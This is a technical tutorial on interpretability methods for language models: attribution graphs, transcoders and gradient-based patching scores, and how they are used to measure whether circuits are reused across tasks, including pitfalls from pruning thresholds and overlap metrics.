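# Finding components that language models reuse across tasks, with attribution graphs and related methods

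## What reuse means in a densely connected model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. One trained model can add numbers, recall capital cities and answer science questions with the same weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how those weights produce the model's behaviour, and one of its long-standing questions is how much different tasks use the same internal parts. This is hard to answer, mostly because of how the architecture connects those parts.

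### Components, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most circuit research describes them in the way that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token enters the model as a vector. A stack of layers follows, and each layer holds a row of attention heads and then an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron: a wide row of simple units, the neurons, between two linear maps). Heads move information between token positions, while an MLP block works on one position at a time. Heads and MLP blocks are the model's components. Each component reads its input from a running sum of vectors, the residual stream, and adds its output back to that sum. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream that layer $\ell$ receives at token position $i$ as

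$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c\ \text{before}\ \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the vector for the token, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ is a vector for its position (in models that have one) and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the output of component $c$. After the last layer an unembedding matrix turns the sum into logits.

Because the stream is a sum, an output from layer 2 is still there at layer 20 unless some component in between has added its negative. Any two layers are therefore directly connected, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues describe this connection with "virtual weights", which are the product of the earlier layer's write matrix and the later layer's read matrix.

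A circuit is a small subgraph of the model that researchers claim produces one behaviour. Anyone looking for a circuit has to decide what its nodes are. Whole components are convenient, but one head or block takes part in many unrelated computations. Neurons are smaller units, but they are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars.

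The usual explanation for this is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap a little. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model of this. A matrix $W$ compresses a long list of features $x$, most of them zero on any one input, into a shorter vector $h = Wx$, and the network reconstructs the list as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by the importance of its feature. When the features are sparse enough, the trained network stores more of them than $h$ has dimensions. This works because features with overlapping directions seldom occur together, and the ReLU, which sets negative values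 to zero, can remove some of the remaining interference. The compression is severe in a real transformer. Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions in the first half of a 50-layer model, and about as many again in the second half.

Researchers use sparse dictionaries to try to undo superposition. A second network learns a large set of directions, only a few of which are active on any input. Together, these directions reproduce the model's activations or, in a transcoder, imitate an MLP block. Most current circuit work uses these directions as its features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses them as nodes of attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output on one prompt.

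Whether two tasks reuse a component depends partly on the unit of analysis. Two tasks that rely on different features inside the same MLP block share that block, as Li and Subramani point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), even if their computations have nothing else in common.

Most of the causal evidence in this field comes from two interventions. In ablation, the researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero, its average or some other baseline, and measures the effect on the task. Activation patching uses two prompts, a clean one that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. The researcher copies one unit's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measures how far the output shifts. Ablation is the less specific test. Removing any part of a network reduces its capacity, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the part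 was involved in the task. Li and Subramani therefore also ablate a random set of components outside the circuit, matched for size and for the mix of heads and MLP blocks, and attribute to the circuit only the damage beyond what this random ablation causes.

### Three claims in one word

People who say that a model reuses a part can mean quite different things by it.

The weakest claim of reuse is that the same unit matters for several tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks they studied, which range from addition to school science questions. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads sent 7.9 times more attention to the marker at the beginning of the text than to the body of the prompt, which does not look like a step in addition. To support a claim that a unit matters for several tasks, an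 analyst has to ablate it on each task and show that this causes more damage than ablating a matched random choice. That is enough to establish importance, but a unit can matter for every task without performing a step specific to any of them.

A model can reuse components across tasks even if the circuits for those tasks are not identical. *Contextual entrainment* is the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt, and *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searches for the attention heads behind it return different sets for different relations. However, the sets share some heads whose effect carries over from one family of relations to another. An intervention that transfers between tasks is better evidence of reuse here than a comparison of two lists of heads.

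A stronger claim is that the unit does the same job in each task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In indirect object identification, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to continue with "Matthew". In Colored Objects, it reads a list of objects with their colours and has to name the colour of one of them. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 (layer 15, head 14 and layer 16, head 15) are important in both tasks, and in both they copy the token they attend to most, a name in one case and a colour in the other. Head 12.3 is also active in both tasks, so a list of active heads would count it as shared, but its effect differs. In indirect object identification, it steers the copying heads away from the repeated name. In Colored Objects,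 its signal spreads over all the candidate colours, and patching other activations into the group of heads it belongs to slightly raised the model's preference for the right answer, by 1–3%.

Such cases may be common. According to *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a head that several tasks use often produces a distinct output for each. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models the same three facts about a small graph and changed only which fact the task concerned. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they could also make the same heads respond to a different fact by adding a vector to an early activation, without changing the written prompt. Whether those heads have a new job depends on how the job is described. "Carries the fact that A links to B" stops being true when the task changes,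 but "carries whichever fact the task needs" may remain true. So an analyst who claims a shared job has to settle on a description first, then show for each task what the unit reads, what it writes and what it changes in later parts of the model.

Reuse can also mean that a wiring pattern recurs with different units in it. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", with the N already given. In the attribution graph, features for each of the three remaining words fed features that promote its first letter, and these fed a feature for the output "DAG". Each word had its own features but followed the same path. A pattern could also recur across tasks, rather than within one prompt. In a 2025 review of circuit research by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how Gemma-2 2B finds the capital of the state that contains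 Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which activate features for the answer Austin, and the Dallas features also activate the Austin features directly. The graph for a question about another city might contain the same triangle with three other groups of features.

Comparing lists of units can't test a claim like this, because two instances of the pattern may have no units in common. The analyst has to count how often the pattern occurs, compare that count with the count from a null model, which keeps some properties of the real graph and randomises the rest, and intervene on several instances to see whether units in corresponding positions play corresponding roles.

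### Why it matters whether models reuse parts

Circuit analysis explains one task at a time. Merullo and colleagues worry that if a model handles every task in its own way, a catalogue with one circuit per task would be no simpler than the model itself. This worry motivates the search for reused components. If the model instead builds its behaviour from a limited set of parts, understanding one circuit makes the next easier to understand.

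Merullo and colleagues found an overlap of about 78% in the heads of the two circuits, which supports the hopeful reading. Not all circuits overlap this much. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for picking a number greater than another shares essentially no heads with the circuit for indirect objects. But Merullo and colleagues patched only paths between heads and let the MLP blocks recompute, so their figure leaves out the MLP blocks, which make up most of the shared set in Llama-3.2-3B, and the measured overlap between two tasks depends a good deal on which components are counted.

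A catalogue also fails if the same blocks appear in every circuit, because the entry for addition then hardly differs from the entry for science questions, and neither explains how the model does the task. Li and Subramani warn that when components are shared this widely, editing a weight matrix to correct one fact may disturb every other behaviour that depends on the matrix. They also allow that training may favour broad sharing because general operations, such as retrieving an item from the context, help a model with new tasks.

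### Sparse networks in biology, dense ones in transformers

The search for recurring wiring patterns comes largely from biology. In *Network motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) defined a motif as a pattern of connections that occurs significantly more often in a real network than in randomised ones. They found motifs in gene regulation, food webs, electronic circuits and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Most of these networks are very sparse. In their data, the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* has 424 nodes and 519 edges, about 0.3% of all ordered pairs of nodes, and the worm's network has 252 nodes and 509 edges, about 0.8%. Edges are also discrete. In the gene network, for example, the analysis codes an edge as 1 if a protein regulates a gene and 0 if it does not.

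Even in the worm, what counts as an edge is a choice, because two neurons can share one synapse or many. Milo and colleagues used a cut-off of five synapses. They were able to check this choice, and found the same motifs in a smaller, stricter data set.

In a transformer, any component can influence any later one. GPT-2 Small has 156 components (12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block), and the only unconnected pairs are heads in the same layer. That leaves 11,298 connections, or 47% of all ordered pairs. The maximum for a directed graph without cycles is 50%. Wang counts 630 million candidate pairs in the same model when the nodes are neurons.

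Most of those connections are presumably weak, and one might hope that the weak ones separate cleanly from the strong. Wang scores each pair by how well the directions that one part writes match the directions that the other reads:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ is the writing matrix, $R$ is the reading matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For a randomly oriented pair, the expected value of $C^2$ is $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the stream (768 in GPT-2 Small), so some coupling is expected by chance. Among pairs of heads, 70–89% lie far from the chance value, some above it and some below. There are many more pairs of neurons. If they were randomly oriented, about 5% would pass a cutoff two standard deviations above chance, which is some 30 million connections in GPT-2 Small, so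 Wang uses corrections for multiple testing developed for genomics.

Those scores come from the weights and describe which channels exist. An attribution graph describes what passed along the channels on one prompt, but it starts out dense too. Ameisen and colleagues compute it from a model that they call a very large fully connected network. The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the virtual weight between the two features, so it can be positive or negative and of any size. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning with their default settings typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%, and it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A pruned graph with 500 nodes and 20,000 edges would have an average of 40 outgoing edges per node, compared with one or two in the bacterium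 and the worm.

A motif search needs a sparse graph, which the analyst must therefore create by setting a threshold. In a densely connected network, recurring patterns and overlapping circuits are likely to appear by chance.

The triangle in the Dallas example is a pattern that biologists call a feed-forward loop, in which one node drives a second and both drive a third. In a graph where every node connects to every later one, each set of three nodes forms such a loop. Keeping a random tenth of the edges in such a graph of 300 nodes still leaves about 4,500 loops, none of which reflects any computation.

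Overlap between circuits can arise almost as easily. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a method that keeps the top 10% keeps 23. If all 23 are MLP blocks, any two circuits must share at least 20 components, whatever the tasks. Li and Subramani came close to this case with one of the two attribution methods they tried, where MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. A plausible reason is that a block with a large output changes the sum that every later component takes as input, and so has some effect on almost any task.

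An analyst therefore starts by building attribution graphs for many prompts, because a single graph is what Lindsey and colleagues call an "execution trace" of one example and can't show reuse. The analyst then compares the graphs within and between tasks, and searches for shared parts either by looking for recurring features and patterns or by optimising masks to identify the parts directly. The candidates must then be tested with interventions and compared with a null model. It is best to choose the threshold and the null model before comparing the graphs, since both are easy to adjust once the overlap is known.

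## Building attribution graphs that can be compared

Two attribution graphs can differ because the model computed differently on the two prompts or because the analyst used different settings to build the graphs. Some settings that look like technical details can determine whether two tasks appear to share a feature.

### Making the model linear around one prompt

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) prompted the open model Qwen-3 14B with "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by a completed example of the same form. The model continued with "an", apparently because it was about to write "accountant". An attribution graph for this prompt should show which features led to "an" and what activated those features.

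A transformer is not linear, so the analyst builds a linear model that matches it on the one prompt being studied. Attribution is easy in a linear model because each output is a sum of contributions from the inputs.

The MLP blocks are the first obstacle, and transcoders take their place. A transcoder takes the vector $h$ that enters an MLP block at one token position and computes

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

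The vector $z$ has one entry per feature, the function $f$ sets most entries to zero, and $\hat{m}$ approximates the block's true output $m$. Each feature has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$), the direction it responds to, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), the direction it adds to $\hat{m}$. Training leaves the language model unchanged and minimises the error between $m$ and $\hat{m}$ while keeping few features active. The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features in each layer. Hanna and Ameisen interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens its decoder vector promotes.

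This is the per-layer version. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in layer $\ell'$ also helps to reconstruct the outputs of all later blocks:

$$\hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} z^{\ell'}$$

Sparse autoencoders, the older kind of dictionary, usually reconstruct the same activations they take in, so the nonlinear MLP block remains between the features of one layer and those of the next. A transcoder stands in for that block by predicting its output from its input.

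Substituting transcoders for every MLP block gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest cross-layer replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding easy prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident. Errors in early layers alter the input to later ones and can compound.

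For a single prompt, the analyst can remove this gap by adding a constant error node at each layer and position. Its value is $m - \hat{m}$, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder did not reproduce. The analyst then freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on this prompt. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much a head takes from each earlier position, and a normalisation denominator rescales the residual stream before it enters a component. With both fixed, attention and normalisation are linear, and the only nonlinearity left is each feature's activation function.

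The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only on the prompt it was built for, and it may compute that output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by perturbing a feature in both models and comparing the changes that followed. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of roughly 60–80%, and the similarity decreased over further layers.

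### Computing the edges

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature node is one feature at one token position. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

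where

- $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature;
- $\ell_s$ and $c_s$ are the layer and token position of the source, and $\ell_t$ and $c_t$ are those of the target;
- $W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the decoder vector with which the source writes to layer $\ell$;
- $W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the encoder vector of the target;
- $J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}$ is the Jacobian (a matrix of derivatives) of the frozen model, which describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position alters the stream where the target reads it.

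With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has a single term, $\ell = \ell_s$. Since the MLP outputs are frozen too, the Jacobian covers only routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. It multiplies the factors for the steps along each route, then adds up these products over all routes. The factor is the identity matrix for a step along the stream, and the attention weight times the head's fixed map from what it reads to what it writes for a step through a head.

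If the "accountant" feature has an activation of 4 and the product of decoder, Jacobian and encoder is 0.25, the edge has a weight of 1. Apart from constant bias terms, the weights of a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to the value that enters its activation function. Tokens and error nodes have outgoing edges of the same form but no incoming edges. Edges into a logit use its unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector in place of the encoder vector.

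Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that one backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. Their open-source library repeats this for each target. To save memory, Hanna and Ameisen kept only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes. A graph then took from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14B model.

An earlier method, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), built paths backwards one node at a time and kept only the $N$ strongest at each length. This search can miss a feature that acts through many weak paths. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edges first, then prune using a measure that counts every path.

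### Cheaper scores for components and neurons

Many models have no transcoders, and training them is expensive. The alternative is to score the model's own heads, MLP blocks or neurons. Activation patching does this directly but needs a separate run for every unit. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient. Li and Subramani write the score of a component $c$ as

$$\hat{e}_c = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

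where $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ is the corrupted prompt, $a_c$ is the component's activation and $L$ is a measure of success, in their case the log-probability of the correct answer. The score predicts how much $L$ would change if the corrupted activation replaced the clean one. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the nodes are the same but each edge from $u$ to $v$ gets a score, which uses the gradient at the input of $v$.

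A straight-line estimate can be far off. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP scores with real activation patching and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the patching results.

The estimate fails completely where the gradient is zero. Suppose success is $L = \min(a, 1)$, and a unit's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers $L$ from 1 to 0. At $a = 3$, however, $L$ is flat, so the score is 0 and the unit seems irrelevant. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the gradient over points between the two prompts:

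$$\hat{e}_c^{\,\mathrm{IG}} = \left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)^{\top}\, \frac{g_0 + g_1 + \dots + g_{m-1}}{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of steps, usually 5, and $g_k$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_c$ when the model receives a blend of the two prompts' token embeddings, with weight $k/m$ on the clean prompt and the rest on the corrupted prompt. If the activation in the example changes linearly with the embeddings, its values at the five steps are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the score is $-3 \times 0.4 = -1.2$, close to the true effect of $-1$. This method takes $m$ gradient computations instead of one.

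The averaging also allows $L$ to be the KL divergence between the patched and normal output distributions. *Beyond Patching* (2026) recommends this choice, since researchers often judge the finished circuit by the same quantity. Plain EAP can't use it, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero.

Relevance patching (RelP) changes the backward pass instead. *RelP* (2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same. In Li and Subramani's version the score is

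$$\hat{e}_c^{\,\mathrm{RelP}} = \left(a_c(x) - a_c(x')\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{rep}}(x')}{\partial a_c}$$

The forward pass that computes $L_{\mathrm{rep}}$ gives the same values as the original model, but RelP changes how gradients are calculated. It treats attention patterns and normalisation denominators as constants, as in an attribution graph. It replaces each activation function $\sigma(u)$ with $u$ times the ratio $\sigma(u)/u$, which is held fixed. In MLP blocks that multiply two vectors, RelP halves the gradient through the product, because otherwise each factor would receive credit for the whole product. RelP needs only one backward pass.

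As written here, RelP puts clean activations into the corrupted run, so a unit that supports the answer gets a positive score, whereas in EAP it gets a negative one. Li and Subramani rank nodes directly. *Beyond Patching* instead adds up the absolute scores of all edges at a node, so edges of opposite sign don't cancel, which can change the ranking. EAP-IG and RelP also often select quite different circuits for the same task.

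### Pruning by influence

A feature can affect the output through other features as well as through its direct edge. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the activations of the "accountant" features, the probability of the right article rose on prompts where the model had been failing to write "an". Most of this improvement disappeared when they held all other features fixed, leaving only direct effects. Part of the effect evidently runs through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

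A pruning rule should therefore count indirect paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total flowing into its target:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|E_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |E_{s' \to t}|}$$

Each row of $A$ now holds the shares of one target's input and sums to 1. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the shares that arrive in two steps, $A^3$ gives those that arrive in three, and so on. The sum over paths of all lengths is

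$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no cycles. The influence of a node $s$ is $\sum_k p_k B_{ks}$, where $k$ runs over the logit nodes and $p_k$ is the probability of each token.

Influence measures the size of an effect and ignores its direction, so two large edges of opposite sign that cancel each other both count as important. Even so, when Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, influence predicted the change in the output better than the direct edge to the logit or the feature's activation did. Between pairs of features, influence and the effect of ablation had a rank correlation of 0.72.

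The rule then sorts nodes by influence and keeps them from the top down until they account for a set share of the total. The defaults in the circuit-tracing paper are about 80% of the influence for nodes, then about 98% of the remaining influence for edges, which typically leaves one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable.

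A graph with three features shows how much the cutoff can matter. The output takes 0.6 of its input from feature $c$ and 0.4 from $b$. Feature $c$ takes 0.5 of its input from $a$ and 0.5 from $b$, while $a$ and $b$ take all of theirs from a single token. The influence of $c$ on the output is therefore 0.6. Feature $b$ contributes 0.4 directly and $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ through $c$, for a total of 0.7. Feature $a$ acts only through $c$, so its influence is 0.3. On another prompt, the graph is the same except that $c$ takes 0.55 from $a$ and 0.45 from $b$.

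| Feature | Influence, prompt 1 | Running share | Influence, prompt 2 | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 0.70 | 43.8% | 0.67 | 41.9% |
| $c$ | 0.60 | 81.3% | 0.60 | 79.4% |
| $a$ | 0.30 | 100% | 0.33 | 100% |

On prompt 1, $b$ and $c$ together pass 80%, so the rule drops $a$. On prompt 2 they fall just short, so the rule keeps $a$. If prompt 2 belongs to another task, the threshold hides the reuse, because the analyst will report that only the second task uses $a$, although its influence differs by just 0.03 between the prompts. The threshold can also create apparent reuse. Given a prompt from a third task on which $a$ again has an influence of 0.33, the analyst will report $a$ as shared between the second and third tasks but not between the first and third. Both graphs in the table keep only $b$ at a threshold of 40% and all three features at 90%, so they look identical at either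 threshold.

Smaller details of the procedure also affect which nodes are kept. Hanna and Ameisen keep the fewest top nodes that reach 80%, as in this example. The pseudocode in the circuit-tracing paper, read literally, keeps only nodes whose running share is at or below 80%, so on prompt 1 it keeps only $b$. The two versions differ by one node, which hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes. The pseudocode also includes tokens in the total, which matters more. The token in the example has an influence of 1, and when it is included, $a$ is excluded on both prompts.

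The pseudocode also recomputes the shares after removing nodes. Removing $a$ from prompt 1 leaves $b$ as the only source for $c$, so the weight of the edge from $b$ to $c$ rises from 0.5 to 1. On prompt 2, where $a$ is kept, the same edge has a weight of 0.45. To compare edges, an analyst should use the weights from before pruning. For nodes, comparing the influences themselves, or repeating the comparison at several thresholds, is safer than relying on the nodes kept at one threshold.

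### What to hold fixed between graphs

Graphs have to use the same units to be comparable. If the units are features, the graphs must use the same set of transcoders, because feature 3829 in one transcoder is unrelated to feature 3829 in another. Attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the model itself.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders give graphs of different shapes. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying a piece of information to stop newer material from drowning it out. Ameisen and colleagues observed that a cross-layer transcoder can represent all this amplification with one feature, whereas a per-layer transcoder has a similar feature in each of many layers. These repeated features lengthen paths and change what survives pruning. Suppose that on prompt 2 above, two features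 in a row replace $c$, each with an influence of 0.6. The total rises from 1.6 to 2.2, and $b$ and the two copies reach 85% of it, so pruning removes $a$ even though the computation is the same. A drawback of cross-layer features is that one feature can merge steps that happen one after another in the original model.

In tests on GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the computation for the same number of active features, even with equal parameter counts. They also found that heavy pruning and very sparse transcoders were both poor ways to get a small graph. They recommend training transcoders with 5–10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

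The target, meaning the output a graph is traced back from, needs to be chosen with the same care. By default, the circuit-tracer library uses the most likely next tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. One prompt may therefore give a graph for a single token, while another, where the model is less certain, gives a weighted mixture for ten. Even with a single target token, much of the graph may concern something other than the task. Hanna and Ameisen found that only a small part of the influence in their graphs ran through features for the planned word. They suspect that much of the rest runs through features that recognise the need for an article and promote both "a" and "an". Tracing back from the difference between the "a" and "an" logits, which the library supports, would cancel the effects of features that raise both equally.

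The choice of contrast prompt also affects EAP-IG and RelP scores. Both methods multiply by the difference between a component's activations on the two prompts, so a component that behaves identically on both scores zero, however much the task depends on it. In Li and Subramani's study, the contrast for an addition problem is a different addition problem. For the science questions and a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, the contrast is the same question with the answer options in another order. Components that recall scientific facts may well behave similarly under both orders, so these circuits probably reflect how the model finds the letter of the right option more than how it knows the answer. Some of the overlap between such tasks could come from using the same kind of contrast.

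A common threshold is hard to define. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to prompts with images, removes every edge whose absolute weight is below a fixed cutoff. Raw edge weights scale with activations, so the same cutoff can be stricter on one prompt than on another. A cumulative threshold adjusts for this scaling but keeps more nodes on prompts where influence is spread widely, and larger sets overlap more by chance. Keeping a fixed number of nodes makes the graphs equal in size but retains a different share of influence in each. None of these methods solves the whole problem, so an analyst should at least report the size of each graph and the share of influence it retains.

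Finally, token positions have to correspond. Each feature node belongs to one position, so the same feature at positions 5 and 7 is two nodes, and the graphs of two prompts of different lengths may seem to share almost nothing. The analyst can use templates that give every prompt the same number of tokens, or match positions by role, such as the last token of the subject or of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen looked for their planning features only at the final position. Li and Subramani add up each component's scores over all positions, which makes any two prompts comparable but hides whether a component acted on the subject or on the final token. The first position needs separate treatment in some models. GPT-2's activations there are unusually large, so Lindsey and colleagues put an extra token in front of each prompt and left it out of the attribution.

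### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did. In the graph for the acronym prompt about "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. This is a serious gap for studying reuse, because some heads work by changing where other heads attend. Merullo and colleagues found one in the indirect object task that directs other heads' attention away from the repeated name. A graph with fixed attention patterns would show the copying in this task but not that head's effect on attention. The graphs also include heads only as part of the edges, so the list of nodes can't show that two tasks share a head.

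Neuronpedia, a website where users can browse features and generate graphs, partly addresses this problem for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Its graphs include features from Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers, and list the pairs of features that caused an attention feature to attend from one position to another.

Error nodes also leave gaps, because they have no incoming edges and every path traced backwards stops at them. Lindsey and colleagues report that errors are often so common that they block the important circuits. Two scores measure this problem. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the tokens to the output through features alone. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with influential nodes counting for more. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about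 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. If a feature appears in one graph but is missing from another with large errors, its contribution may be inside the error nodes. An analyst can guard against this by setting a minimum replacement score before comparing graphs.

Edges also don't show how a feature combines its inputs. Suppose one feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 1.5)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 0.5)$. When both inputs equal 1, each feature has two incoming edges of weight 1, so the graphs look the same. If one input falls to 0, the first feature switches off because it needs both inputs, while the second stays on because it needs only one. Only an intervention or another prompt can reveal this difference. The graph can also miss inhibition, because its feature nodes include only active features and so leave out any feature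 that others have suppressed to zero.

Transcoders may also split a single mechanism into many features. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show many separate lookup features, each for particular combinations of inputs. Two sums could then share few features even if the model solves both the same way. Little overlap between feature graphs is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't reuse a mechanism.

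### Current tools

The circuit-tracer library computes, prunes and displays graphs, lets users group similar features into supernodes, and runs interventions. The README of *circuit-tracer* lists ready-made transcoders for these models:

| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes, in two sizes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | none listed |
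| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes | none listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none listed | yes |

Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* also includes cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 graphs require nnsight, a separate library for reading and changing a model's activations. According to Neuronpedia, nnsight lets circuit-tracer handle any model in the Transformers library after a short set-up, though someone still has to supply the transcoders. The README describes nnsight support as experimental and slower.

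Training transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a data-centre GPU, would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,800 hours for the 9B model with 5 million features and three times the training text. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, using their open-source library, which passes the result to circuit-tracer. EAP-IG and RelP need no such training.

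The software version is another setting to hold fixed. The default edge threshold in the README is 0.98, while the sample code in Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' paper uses 0.95. According to release notes from Decode Research, which maintains the library, versions before 0.3.1 made the error nodes too large for skip transcoders, a variant with an extra linear connection from input to output. This affected graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made with this variant, and analysts should recompute such graphs before comparing them with newer ones.

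## Measuring overlap within and between tasks

Once scores are comparable across prompts, an analyst can count the units that recur among the prompts of one task and those that recur across tasks. Both counts need reference values, because some overlap arises by chance and two samples of prompts from the same task rarely give exactly the same circuit.

### From scores to consensus sets

Li and Subramani score every unit on each prompt separately and keep the top $K$% as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. From the circuits of $n$ prompts they form the task's consensus set, which holds every unit that appears in at least a share $P$ of them:

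$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c \in C_i] \ge P \right\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[c \in C_i]$ is 1 if the circuit contains the unit and 0 if it doesn't. Reuse@$P$ is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the consensus set covers, and it measures consistency within a task:

$$\mathrm{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To compare tasks $A$ and $B$, Li and Subramani compute the Jaccard index of their consensus sets:

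$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_P^A \cap S_P^B|}{|S_P^A \cup S_P^B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Some papers call it Intersection over Union, or IoU. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) applies it to circuit edges. The paper separately measures how well one task's circuit supports another task, since a circuit may support another task even if it shares few edges with that task's own circuit.

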